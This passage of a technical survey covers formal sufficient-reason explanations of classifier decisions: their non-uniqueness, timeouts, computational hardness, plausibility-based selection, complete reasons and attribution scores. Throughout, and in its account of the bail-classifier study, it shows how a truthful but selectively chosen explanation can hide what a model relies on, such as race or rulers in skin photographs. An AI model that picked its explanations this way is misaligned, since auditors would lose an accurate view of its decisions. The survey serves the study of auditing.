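The program drops pixel 3 and then pixel 1. Dropping pixel 2 as well would bring the total cost for class 1 to 12, which is over budget, so pixel 2 becomes the explanation. Dropping pixels 2 and 3 instead would also have fit both budgets, at 10 and 7, and left pixel 1 as the explanation. The result still depends on the order, which the program now works out from the costs, so a different cost rule could give a different explanation. FAME also finishes by testing the remaining pixels one at a time, in an order that someone has to supply.

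The first stage relies on cautious estimates, so its result may still contain unnecessary pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore pass it to VeriX+, which *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced as the successor to VeriX. VeriX+ tests blocks of consecutive pixels together, which gives the same answer as testing them one at a time but takes fewer checks. The table compares VeriX+ alone with the two stages combined.

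| Network | VeriX+ alone: features | Seconds | FAME, then VeriX+: features | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 | 13.9 | 224.4 | 13.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 | 56.7 | 113.5 | 33.8 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313.4 | 56.2 | 332.7 | 9.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338.3 | 185.0 | 322.4 | 138.1 |

Boumazouza and colleagues describe their explanations as consistently smaller, but on one of the four networks they were larger. Both methods are designed to end with a minimal reason, and they ran on the same networks. Since the average sizes of their reasons differ, the two methods must have given different reasons for at least some of the same decisions, so the choice of method can affect which explanation an overseer sees.

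### When the verifier runs out of time

Checking a typical neural network exactly is an NP-complete problem, so some checks may take too long to finish. VeriX allows 300 seconds for each check. If the verifier has not returned an answer by then, VeriX keeps the feature, because the feature has not been proved unnecessary. The final set of features is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

Suppose a timeout occurs in order A of the loan example, when the program tries to drop age. The program keeps age, drops purpose and credit, and keeps balance. The explanation is {age, balance}, although balance alone was enough. An overseer who took this for a minimal reason would wrongly conclude that age was needed. A timeout could even leave in a feature that the model ignores.

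Some verifiers are faster because they only estimate the range of possible outputs and give up when the estimate is inconclusive. When Wu and colleagues tried one of these on MNIST, the average explanation grew from 180.6 pixels to 330.8, so on average at least 150 pixels were included only because the verifier was weaker.

A limit on total time has a similar effect, since any feature the program has not reached when time runs out stays in the explanation. With 100 seconds per MNIST image, the standard algorithm in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* produced explanations of 409 pixels on average, and the faster version produced explanations of 204. Anyone comparing the lengths of two explanations therefore needs to know whether both searches finished.

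### How large the explained networks were

The networks in the 2018 experiments had one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. For MNIST, they only had to tell two digits apart, and finding a minimal reason took 53 seconds on average. Later tools handle larger networks, but some tests still use very small ones. The fully connected MNIST network in the FAME experiments has two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Boumazouza and colleagues also explained a small residual network that classifies photographs, but note that their estimates become looser as networks get deeper.

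With an exact verifier, VeriX took over three and a half hours to explain a convolutional network's classification of one traffic sign. With the faster, inexact verifier, it took nearly two and a half hours on a network with about 106,000 neurons. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, an explanation took about 20 minutes for the largest network, which has about 4.2 million weights, going by its listed layer sizes, and classifies small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset.

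These tools are far from able to explain large language models. A language model with 4 billion weights, small by current standards, has about a thousand times as many as that CIFAR-10 network. A long prompt would also require thousands of checks, each much harder. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* acknowledges that verifiers do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models of any kind. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* includes one language test, on a small classifier of medical text, but it varies a numerical encoding of each sentence rather than the words.

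The guarantees also cover only very small changes to the input. In the CIFAR-10 test, each pixel value could vary by 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so no other image saved in that format would fall within the range. Wider ranges produce longer reasons. On MNIST, increasing the allowed change from 0.007 to 0.012 raised the average length from 59 pixels to 219.

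### Searching for a smallest reason

A provider could avoid some of the arbitrariness by promising to show a smallest reason, but the deletion algorithm cannot guarantee one. In order B, the program drops credit and so ends with two features, even though credit alone would have been enough.

Ignatiev and colleagues therefore used a different algorithm, based on the hitting sets from the previous section. The program collects sets of features that alter the decision when changed together. It then picks a smallest hitting set for the collection and uses the verifier to check whether that set guarantees the decision. If it doesn't, the program uses the counterexample to add another set to the collection and tries again. A candidate that passes is a smallest reason, because no smaller set includes a feature from every set collected so far.

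On the loan approval, the search could go like this:

| Candidate | Enough? | Features changed in the counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| none | No | age, purpose, credit, balance |
| {age} | No | purpose, credit, balance |
| {purpose} | No | age, credit, balance |
| {credit} | Yes | |

After the third check, {credit} and {balance} were equally good candidates. The program happened to try {credit} first, so the overseer never sees {balance}.

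This search can take exponentially many checks, and there is a theoretical reason to expect no fast alternative. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, prove that finding a smallest reason for a neural network is "$\Sigma_2^P$-complete" when the other features can vary within a range. Computer scientists widely believe that such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. A correct answer to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but checking a guess here requires proving that no input breaks the guarantee, which is itself a hard problem. If the other features take fixed baseline values instead, one run of the network is enough to check a guess, and the problem is only NP-complete.

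Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that, in the worst case, guaranteeing a reason within a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$ of the smallest size is just as hard as finding the smallest reason, where $n$ is the number of input features. For an image with 784 pixels, that factor is about 28. These results describe how difficulty grows in the worst case, so the search may be much easier for a particular network.

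In their 2018 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues tested whether searching for the smallest reason was worth the extra effort. They ran both algorithms on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features, allowing 30 minutes to explain every case in a dataset. The search for smallest reasons finished on nine datasets, where minimal reasons averaged 7.5 features and smallest reasons averaged 6.7. The largest gap was on hepatitis data, where the averages were 11.4 and 9.4, and finding a smallest reason took 2.89 seconds per case instead of 0.06. On MNIST, the search found no smallest reasons within an hour. The researchers concluded that the advantage of smallest reasons "seems questionable".

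### Neural additive models

That conclusion does not hold for every network. A *neural additive model* has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs. It makes one decision if the total is at least zero and the other if the total is below zero.

This structure makes smallest reasons much easier to find. Suppose the total is $m$ points above the threshold, and write $d_i$ for the furthest that feature $i$'s contribution could fall within the allowed range. Because the contributions simply add up, the worst case for a group of free features is the sum of their separate worst cases. A set $S$ is therefore sufficient exactly when

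$$\sum_{i \notin S} d_i \le m$$

To free as many features as possible, the program should free those with the smallest $d_i$ and fix those with the largest. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* first uses a verifier on the small networks to rank the features by $d_i$. It then finds how many of the top-ranked features must be fixed by repeatedly halving the range of possible answers. With 30 features, this search takes about five checks of the full model, whereas the deletion algorithm takes 30.

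The table compares the average size and time with those of the deletion algorithm in two orders.

| Dataset | Smallest reason | Deletion, sensitivity order | Deletion, listed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.00 features, 36 s | 16.27 features, 637 s | 16.58 features, 635 s |
| Credit | 3.76 features, 133 s | 3.82 features, 408 s | 12.42 features, 474 s |
| FICO HELOC (home loans) | 5.59 features, 318 s | 9.45 features, 250 s | 15.60 features, 146 s |

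The sensitivity order came very close to the smallest size on the Credit data but hardly helped on Breast Cancer, where its reasons were four times as long as necessary. An overseer can't assume that a heuristic that works well on one dataset will work on another. The new method was also much faster on two datasets but was the slowest of the three methods on FICO HELOC.

Several reasons can still tie for smallest. The points system from the first section requires four points and awards 3, 2, 2 and 1 for four features. An applicant with all eight points has four smallest reasons, each with two features: the three-point feature with any one of the others, or the two two-point features together. A method that fixes the features with the largest $d_i$ always chooses the three-point feature and one of the two-point features. It never shows the pair of two-point features, which is just as small.

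### Reasons that hold with a given probability

A provider might accept a small chance of error in exchange for a shorter reason. This weaker requirement makes the deletion algorithm less reliable, because fixing an extra feature can make the decision less certain.

For example, suppose a form has two boxes and a model accepts it if both are ticked or both are blank. People tick each box 1% of the time, independently of the other, and one applicant has ticked both. Fixing both boxes guarantees acceptance. Fixing only one gives a 1% probability of acceptance, since the other box is probably blank. Fixing neither gives about 98%, because nearly everyone leaves both blank, so the empty set is a valid reason at a 95% level. The deletion algorithm never finds it, because it starts with both boxes fixed and dropping either one lowers the probability to 1%.

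*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows how much difficulty this causes. Even for a decision tree, finding a minimal reason of this kind is NP-hard, whereas finding a strict minimal reason takes only polynomial time. For neural networks, the problem remains NP-hard when the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. Finding the smallest such reason is harder still, because under standard assumptions no efficient method can guarantee an answer within any fixed factor of the smallest size.

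The search is different when the explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general rather than one decision. Bassan, Huang and Katz measure how often the decision would stay the same when a given set of features is fixed, averaged over all inputs. Fixing more features never lowers this average. In the two-box example, it rises from 96% with neither box fixed to 98% with one and 100% with both. With a fixed dataset, an efficient algorithm can then find a minimal set of features, even for a neural network, and can get within a constant factor of the smallest. Such a set shows an overseer which features the model generally relies on, but it may not explain the decision about the applicant who ticked both boxes.

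### Networks trained to give short reasons

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by training the network to produce a reason along with its decision. The network gives each feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features above a chosen threshold form the reason. During training, a second run keeps those features and replaces the others with baseline values, random values or values chosen to try to change the decision. Training then minimises

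$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

The first term penalises wrong decisions, $L_{\text{faith}}$ penalises a different decision on the second run, and $L_{\text{card}}$ penalises long reasons. Bassan, Eliav and Gur report that the networks gave short, faithful reasons much faster than methods that search after training, with similar accuracy.

Training encourages sufficiency but does not prove it, so an overseer would still need a verifier to be certain. The provider also exerts its control at an earlier stage, by setting $\lambda$, $\xi$ and the threshold, and the network learns which of several possible reasons to give. The provider cannot write down that learned preference for an overseer to inspect, as it could with a deletion order.

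### What a small reason is worth

Researchers commonly assume that smaller reasons are better, and there are good arguments for this. A person can read three features more easily than thirty. A smaller reason also covers more cases. If a model has $n$ yes-or-no features, a reason that fixes $k$ of them guarantees the decision for $2^{n-k}$ inputs. With 20 features, a reason of size 10 covers 1,024 inputs, while one of size 3 covers 131,072. Wu and colleagues go further and suggest size as a rough proxy for how trustworthy a reason is, because their sensitivity order produced reasons that were smaller and more sensible.

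The argument about coverage is based on counts of possible inputs, not real people. It also weakens when features have more than two values. Suppose one loan applicant in 500 has a credit score of exactly 750, while one in 200 is aged 30 and wants an education loan. Then {age, purpose} covers 2.5 times as many applicants as {credit}, even though it is longer.

An explanation may also be short because it is wrong. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* tested replacing the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples per check. The resulting reasons were smaller than the true smallest ones, at 2.67 features instead of 3.76 on the Credit data, but only 31% of them were sufficient. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, a popular sampling method called Anchors gave sufficient sets for 25% of MNIST images and 3% of CIFAR-10 images. Comparing reasons by size is useful only if they have all been proved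 sufficient.

Even then, size may not narrow the choice much. The majority neuron's 462 minimal reasons, for example, are all the same size. Size also depends on how the provider divides the input into features. If the loan form combined age and purpose into a single field, all three reasons for the approval would have one feature each.

The most serious problem is that a reason's size is unrelated to whether an overseer needs to see it. Someone investigating whether the lender uses age would want to know about {age, purpose}. That reason has a one-in-six chance of appearing with a random deletion order, but it never appears if the provider always shows a smallest reason.

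## Choosing the reason that people find most plausible

A provider could also ignore length and show the reason that makes the most sense to a person. For the loan approval, that would probably be {credit} rather than {age, purpose}.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but not faithful, meaning it convinces people but misdescribes how the model decides. Faithfulness is usually hard to establish because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Researchers rely on indirect measures instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the validity of those measures as an open problem. A proof of sufficiency avoids part of this difficulty because it shows that the features in a minimal reason guarantee the decision.

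Even with the proof, a biased selection of reasons can mislead an overseer. Suppose a decision has 16 minimal reasons, like the typical Compas decision, and each has an independent 10% chance of looking sensible. A provider who picks one at random shows a sensible reason 10% of the time. A provider who picks the most plausible one shows a sensible reason 81% of the time, because only one of the 16 needs to look sensible. Although both providers make only true statements, an overseer who takes the second provider's explanations as typical will think the model is far more sensible than it is.

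### How plausibility enters the choice

The simplest way is for a person to look through several reasons and pick one. Audemard and colleagues instead built the choice into the search, in *On Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2022). They argue that nobody can take in thousands of reasons, and that a single arbitrary reason may be much worse for the recipient than another one the program could have found. Their program therefore uses a model of the recipient's preferences, which can take four forms:

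- a list of allowed features, which can leave out technical terms, protected features and features that the person cannot change
- a logical condition that every explanation must meet, for example to comply with a regulation
- a ranking of features into groups, where the program first avoids the least welcome group, then the next
- a cost for each feature, where the program looks for the reason with the lowest total

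Given a ranking of features, the program can try removing the least welcome ones first. Assigning each feature a penalty instead allows trade-offs. If age and purpose have penalties of 1 each, and credit and balance have penalties of 3 each, the program chooses {age, purpose}, which has the lowest total, 2, even though it is the longest of the three reasons.

Audemard and colleagues tested costs on random forests for 22 datasets. To save time, they searched for sets of features that guarantee the decision in more than half of the trees. Such a set is always sufficient but may contain unnecessary features. The table shows the average number of sets that tied for the lowest cost, counting only cases where the program found all of them within a minute.

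| Dataset | Equal costs | Costs from SHAP | Costs from the forest's feature importance | Costs from word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 41.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Student mathematics | 44.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Heart disease | 41.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Compas | 6.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

With equal costs, the lowest-cost explanations are the smallest sets. The other columns show that unequal costs break most of the ties, as almost any unequal costs would, but not that the remaining explanations are better. No users supplied the costs, and only the last scheme, which favours features whose names contain common words, is meant to estimate what a reader would understand.

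The PyXAI library offers these options to anyone. According to its *Preferences* documentation page, users can exclude features from explanations, and the program returns an empty list if it then can't compute an explanation. An auditor would want to see that empty list. Audemard and colleagues give the example of a college applicant for whom every reason for admission includes a protected feature, coming from a rich hometown, which shows that the decision was biased. But they also recommend keeping protected features out of explanations whenever possible. The same search can therefore reveal that a model depends on a feature or hide the feature, so an overseer needs to know which exclusions the provider set.

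Other methods make an explanation convincing by tying it to known cases. *On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests*, for instance, describes a search for reasons that cover as many reference cases as possible.

Researchers can also score plausibility by asking people to mark the part of an input that they think justifies the answer, then measuring how closely an explanation matches it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, includes agreement with human knowledge and intuition among the properties that explanations should have. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this kind of scoring "tempting yet dangerous". If a model recognises boats by the water around them, an unfaithful explanation that highlights the boat scores higher than a faithful one that highlights the water.

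### Models that decide on meaningless inputs

Whether this matters in practice depends on how often models rely on things that make no sense to people. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to find out. The program masks features one at a time by replacing them with average values, always choosing the feature whose loss reduces the model's confidence least. Once it has masked everything, it restores features in reverse order until the confidence reaches a set threshold. The restored features form a "sufficient input subset". The program then sets them aside and searches the remaining features for another. These subsets meet the baseline version of sufficiency, which is a weaker guarantee than a strict minimal reason gives.

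They applied the method to networks that predict how a beer reviewer rated the aroma. In some reviews, people had marked the sentences about aroma. When a network was given only those sentences, its predicted rating often fell too low to preserve the decision, so the explanation a person would have chosen was not sufficient. For some reviews, "delicious" or "very nice" alone was enough for another network to predict a good aroma, which suggests it did not reliably distinguish praise for the aroma from general praise.

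Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found more extreme cases in image classifiers. They took three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and kept only the 5% of each image's pixels that the search masked last, or about 51 pixels. The table gives the percentage of test images that the networks classified correctly.

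| Network | Full images | Chosen 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | New networks trained and tested on chosen 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 |

Four people tried to classify 100 of these reduced images and got 19.2% right on average. Guessing would give 10%, and people get about 94% on the full photographs.

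On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, a standard network needed on average only 9% of an image's pixels to be at least 90% confident. These pixels were often near the edges of the image, away from the object. For a pizza, they mostly showed the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they showed sky.

A mostly blank image is unlike anything in the training data, so the networks' confidence might have been a quirk of the masking. The last column of the table is evidence against this, because new networks learned to classify unseen images from the chosen pixels alone. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the original network's prediction guided the choice of pixels, so the pattern of which pixels remain could itself reveal the class. Existing networks also did poorly on pixels chosen by other networks. A ResNet18 trained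 on full images classified only 25.8% of images correctly from the pixels another ResNet18 chose.

The study also gives a reason to doubt Wu and colleagues' suggestion that short explanations are more trustworthy. On CIFAR-10, the sufficient subsets were smaller when the network was wrong than when it was right. Training a network to resist deliberately altered images did not prevent the problem. Combining several networks made the subsets larger, and so did randomly blanking 20% of the pixels in training and testing. The blanking also raised accuracy on corrupted images by five or six percentage points, but lowered it on ordinary images by one to three points.

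*Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) later applied sufficient input subsets to language models that work on software.

For an auditor, these strange subsets are the most valuable result of the search. Carter and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which appeared in photographs because dermatologists already suspected cancer. Suppose that, in one photograph, either the ruler or the lesion alone is enough for the classifier to diagnose cancer. A provider who chooses the most plausible explanation will show the lesion, and the hospital will not find out about the ruler. Carter and colleagues conclude that steering explanations towards human expectations may mislead people into thinking that a model works as intended.

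### When an odd reason is an artefact

Some odd reasons do deserve suspicion, because the search for reasons created them. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) illustrates this with a hypothetical model that rates a beer's taste from a review. The model links each word of praise or criticism to the nearest word for taste, smell or appearance, and treats masked words as neutral.

The model gives the review "Tastes good, refreshing." a taste score of 0.6. Either {Tastes, good} or {Tastes, refreshing} is enough for that score, and both are genuine explanations because "good" and "refreshing" each describe the taste and carry a score of 0.6.

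The second review is "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." By the model's rules, its taste score is 1, which comes from the first "amazing". But "Tastes" and the second "amazing" also pass the test. In the full review, the model counts the second "amazing" only towards the smell. When "smell" is masked, the nearest remaining word for that "amazing" to describe is "Tastes", so the model counts it towards the taste. SHAP does better here, scoring the first "amazing" 0.42 and the second 0.08.

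A plausibility filter would not catch this artefact, because the genuine reason and the false one are identical when printed as words ("Tastes", "amazing"). A better test is to restore some of the masked words. If "smell" is restored, the second "amazing" no longer counts towards the taste and the score falls to 0, whereas the genuine reason still gives 1 whichever original words are restored.

The strict definition of sufficiency also rules out the artefact, because changing the first "amazing" to "horrible" would make the taste score negative. But it rules out the genuine reason too, because enough repetitions of "horrible" in the other positions would have the same effect. Before dismissing an odd-looking reason, an overseer should therefore check what the search substituted for the missing features.

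### How plausible explanations affect trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested what happens when a provider chooses the features in an explanation to suit the audience. They built a classifier for bail decisions that openly used race and gender. They then generated simple rules that closely matched its outputs, excluding race and gender and favouring features that people would expect, such as earlier failures to appear in court. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw these rules than when they saw the classifier itself, because the rules left out race and gender.

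The rules reproduced the classifier's decisions through other features correlated with race and gender. A strict sufficiency check would not allow this, so the rules were not minimal reasons. The study is still relevant because a provider with a preference order over features has the same control over which features people see, and does not have to show them anything inaccurate.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from 2026 in which language models explained their own incorrect answers and people often found the explanations persuasive. Neither this work nor the bail study tested an overseer choosing among several proven reasons, so the size of the effect in that situation is uncertain.

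### The case for suiting the listener

People who ask why something happened rarely want every cause. Researchers such as Tania Lombrozo and Tim Miller have studied how people choose among them. *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) summarises this research, reporting that people favour causes that explain why one thing happened rather than a particular alternative, short explanations that apply to many situations, and unusual events over ordinary ones. *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG* (2024) adds that explanations should be relevant to the listener. At a bank where most customers hold over 50,000 but few have a credit score over 700, people would tend to explain the loan approval by the credit score.

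Even a faithful explanation is of little use if nobody can follow it. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be plausible for people to understand it. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), users found technically correct explanations unintelligible and asked for concrete examples linked to care work.

Choosing by preference does little harm when the explanation is only a teaching aid. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) ranks the many valid explanations of a step in a puzzle such as Sudoku by a weighted count of the facts and rules they use. They all prove the same number in the same cell, whichever one a player prefers. But an auditor uses an explanation as evidence about the model, and a different explanation may support a different conclusion.

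Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, offer the most developed defence of fitting explanations to listeners. In their example, Bob asks Alice why she is tanned and she answers that she was just in Rome. This is a good answer if Bob can infer that it was sunny there, but a poor one if he knows that it rained all week or already knew about the trip. In their model, the listener starts with a range of possible situations and rules out those that do not fit the answer, and the speaker chooses what to say by considering how the listener will interpret it.

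Their model also shows how a true answer can mislead. Suppose Bob knows that Alice tans if she goes to Rome and it is sunny there, or if she visits a tanning salon. Five combinations of these facts would explain her tan, and four of them include the salon. If Bob considers all five equally likely, he starts out 80% sure that she visited the salon. If Alice then gives Rome as the reason, only two combinations remain, one with the salon and one without, so he is now 50% sure. If she did both, her answer is true and sensible, but it has made him less sure of the salon visit, which also happened.

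This matters little between friends, but a provider may have a reason not to answer Bob's question about the salon. Jacovi and Goldberg argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) that plausibility is best seen as an incentive of the explainer, and that pursuing it in AI explanations is therefore an ethical issue.

The most plausible explanation also isn't always the one that best suits the listener. A refused applicant may want to know which features to change. An auditor who already assumes that a lender uses credit scores learns little from {credit}, just as Bob would learn little if he already knew that Alice had been in Rome. That auditor would learn more from {age, purpose}, because a loan officer would be inclined to doubt that reason.

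## Showing all the reasons, or a summary of them

A provider could avoid choosing among the minimal reasons by showing all of them. For the loan approval, they fit on one line: the applicant is 30 and wants the loan for education, or has a credit score of 750, or has a balance of 60,000. Joining all the minimal reasons with "or" gives what Darwiche and Hirth call the *complete reason* for a decision. They prove that anyone who has it can recover exactly those minimal reasons.

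The complete reason still describes only one decision. If an applicant meets the credit condition and no other, the complete reason is just {credit}, which reveals nothing about the lender's rule for education loans.

### When the complete reason is short enough to read

A statement with millions of "or"s is useless to a reader. But because of the duality between the two kinds of reason, every minimal reason contains at least one feature from each contrastive reason, so the complete reason can also be a list of conditions joined by "and", one for each contrastive reason. For the loan approval, the conditions are "age or credit or balance" and "purpose or credit or balance". The earlier example with 20 separate pairs of features has 1,048,576 minimal reasons, but its complete reason needs only 20 short conditions.

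Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, illustrate this with a college applicant called Luna. She passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, has applied before and comes from a rich hometown. Her admission has four minimal reasons, each with three features. The complete reason is that she comes from a rich hometown and meets three further conditions:

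- she passed the exam or has good grades
- she passed the exam or has work experience
- she has applied before, has good grades or has work experience

Darwiche and Ji can write the complete reason for a decision tree's decision without first finding any minimal reasons. Their method starts at the top question and builds a formula for each question it reaches. The formula has one part for each branch, joined with "and". For the branch that the applicant took, the part is the formula for the rest of that branch. For every other branch, the part is "the applicant's answer to this question, or the formula for that branch". The end of a branch counts as true if it gives the applicant's decision, and false otherwise.

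Suppose a tree for the loan rule tests balance, then credit, then age, then purpose, and approves as soon as the results allow it. The balance test gives "balance, or whatever the credit test gives". The credit test gives "credit, or whatever the age test gives", and the last two tests together give "age and purpose". The combined result is "balance, or credit, or both age and purpose", which is correct. The method uses the ranges between the tree's thresholds, so "balance" here means a balance over 50,000, not exactly 60,000.

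The formula grows only in proportion to the tree, but a large tree can still produce an unreadable formula. In the experiments by Audemard and colleagues, contrastive reasons had a median size of two features on the Compas data and three on the lending data. A typical Compas decision had 13 of these reasons, which an overseer could read in a minute or two, but a typical lending decision had 157.

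Smaller trees help a lot. Audemard and colleagues let their trees grow without a size limit, while Darwiche and Ji pruned theirs, removing branches that added little accuracy.

| Dataset | Unlimited trees: nodes | Accuracy | Minimal reasons, median | Pruned tree: nodes | Accuracy | Minimal reasons, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 1,230 | 66.0% | 16 | 55 | 71.2% | 1.7 |
| Spambase | 536 | 91.9% | 15,712 | 189 | 91.5% | 35.8 |

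Pruning may not explain the whole gap. Audemard and colleagues counted every threshold as a separate yes-or-no feature, whereas Darwiche and Ji counted each original feature once. Still, the pruned trees were about as accurate or better, so a provider who has to explain decisions may be able to make the complete reason readable without losing much accuracy. To do the same for a neural network, someone would first have to convert it into a tree or a similar diagram.

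### Features in every reason, and features in any

If the complete reason is too long, the provider can summarise it with two lists. The *core* contains the features in every minimal reason, and the *relevant set* contains those in at least one. The loan approval has an empty core, since its three reasons share no feature, and all four features are relevant. Luna's core is {rich hometown}, and all five of her features are relevant.

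A feature belongs to the core exactly when it is a contrastive reason by itself, meaning that some change to that feature alone would alter the decision.

A decision can stay the same even when its core features change. The earlier model, which accepts a form if both boxes are ticked or both are blank, is an example. When both are ticked, both boxes are in the core. Changing only one leads to rejection, but changing both leads to acceptance again. Darwiche and Hirth prove that when a decision stays the same after a change to its core features, the decisions before and after the change have no minimal reason in common.

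Audemard and colleagues prove that both lists take polynomial time to compute for a decision tree, even when there are too many minimal reasons to list. The table gives their medians for four datasets and the average number of yes-or-no features in the trees.

| Dataset | Features in the tree | Features in one minimal reason | Core | Relevant set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 46 | 6 | 3 | 16 |
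| Recidivism | 148 | 14 | 6 | 60 |
| Spambase | 265 | 15 | 9 | 68 |
| Lending loan | 1,131 | 16 | 8 | 226 |

The core can account for about half of the features in a typical reason. These features appear in every reason, so an overseer would see them whichever reason was chosen. The other half come from a much larger pool, which is how a lending decision can have hundreds of trillions of reasons. The relevant set shows which features are in that pool but not which of them occur together in a reason.

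### Three scores built from the full set

Attribution scores offer more detail than the two lists. Write $M$ for the set of minimal reasons and $M_i$ for those that contain feature $i$. Biradar and colleagues study three scores:

- The *Holler-Packel index* is the number of minimal reasons that contain the feature, $|M_i|$.
- The *Deegan-Packel index* also counts those reasons, but gives a reason with $k$ features a weight of $1/k$: $\sum_{S \in M_i} 1/|S|$.
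- The *responsibility index* is one divided by the size of the smallest reason that contains the feature, $\max_{S \in M_i} 1/|S|$, or zero if no reason contains it.

The first two come from game theory, where they measure the power of voters who can form winning coalitions. The third comes from a measure of how responsible a cause is for an outcome.

In *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, Yu and colleagues independently proposed dividing a feature's Holler-Packel index by the total number of minimal reasons. The result, *formal feature attribution* (FFA), is the share of minimal reasons that contain the feature. The scores for the loan approval follow, with the earlier SHAP scores for comparison.

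| Feature | Holler-Packel | FFA | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Purpose | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Credit | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 5/12 |
| Balance | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 5/12 |

A feature's FFA score is the chance that a minimal reason includes it, if every minimal reason is equally likely to be picked. For age, that chance is one in three. Running the deletion algorithm in random orders does not estimate this score, because it produces {age, purpose} only one time in six. A provider who averaged over many runs would therefore report half the correct score for age.

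Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, apply FFA to finite automata, which are simple machines that read a word one symbol at a time and accept or reject it. They describe FFA as an "unbiased" measure of each feature's influence. It is unbiased in that nobody chooses one reason over the others, but somebody still has to choose the score, and that choice can reverse the ranking.

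Suppose a lender approves anyone who is over 20 or who passes at least one of two checks in each of ten areas, such as income and employment. An applicant over 20 who passes all 20 checks has 1,025 minimal reasons for approval: age alone, and the 1,024 ways to take one check from each area. Age is in only one of these reasons, so its FFA is about 0.1%, while each check's is about 50%. The Deegan-Packel index gives age 1 and each check 51.2. The responsibility index gives age 1 and each check 0.1. FFA and the Deegan-Packel index therefore rank age far below every check, even though age alone is enough for approval.

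### What the axioms settle

Biradar and colleagues justify each score with a set of properties, or axioms, that no other score satisfies in full. All three scores satisfy two of these axioms. *Symmetry* requires that renumbering the features make no difference, and *null feature* requires that a feature in no minimal reason score zero. SHAP violates the second, because it can give a positive score to a feature that is in no minimal reason.

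The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices also satisfy *minimal monotonicity*. If a feature keeps all its minimal reasons and perhaps gains others, its score can't fall, and the score stays the same if those reasons don't change. The two indices differ only in what the scores must add up to, which is the combined size of all the reasons for Holler-Packel and the number of reasons for Deegan-Packel.

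These properties determine every score, which can be shown by induction on the number of reasons. If there is only one reason and it has $k$ features, symmetry divides the total equally among them, so each gets 1 under Holler-Packel and $1/k$ under Deegan-Packel. If there are several reasons, a feature that is missing from at least one of them can be scored using a second decision, which has only the reasons that contain that feature. The second decision has fewer reasons, so the feature's score there is already determined, and by monotonicity its score in the original decision is the same. Any features that are in every reason share the rest of the total equally.

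The responsibility index needs different axioms:

- A feature must score at least as high as another if its smallest reason is no larger.
- A feature whose only minimal reason is itself alone must score 1.
- If someone merges several relevant features into one, the merged feature must not score more than the separate features did in total. The two amounts must be equal if the merged features were the smallest reason for each of them.

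The axioms clarify the choice between the three scores but don't settle it, and Biradar and colleagues do not argue for any one of them. To choose between Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel, for example, a provider has to decide whether a ten-feature reason should add ten points to the total or one.

They also prove that no score can satisfy symmetry, null feature and minimal monotonicity if the features' scores must always add up to 1. Suppose a decision has the single reason {1, 2}, so features 1 and 2 score 1/2 each. If another decision has the reasons {1, 2} and {3, 4}, features 1 and 2 must still score 1/2 each, because the reasons that contain them are unchanged. By the same argument, features 3 and 4 score 1/2 each, so the total is 2.

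FFA has a related problem. In the same example, the FFA of feature 1 falls from 100% to 50% when {3, 4} becomes a reason, even though the reasons that include feature 1 have not changed. An overseer who compares percentages between two decisions, or two versions of a model, could mistake this for a change in how the model uses the feature. Showing the raw counts avoids this mistake, because feature 1's count stays the same.

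### Models built to fool SHAP and LIME

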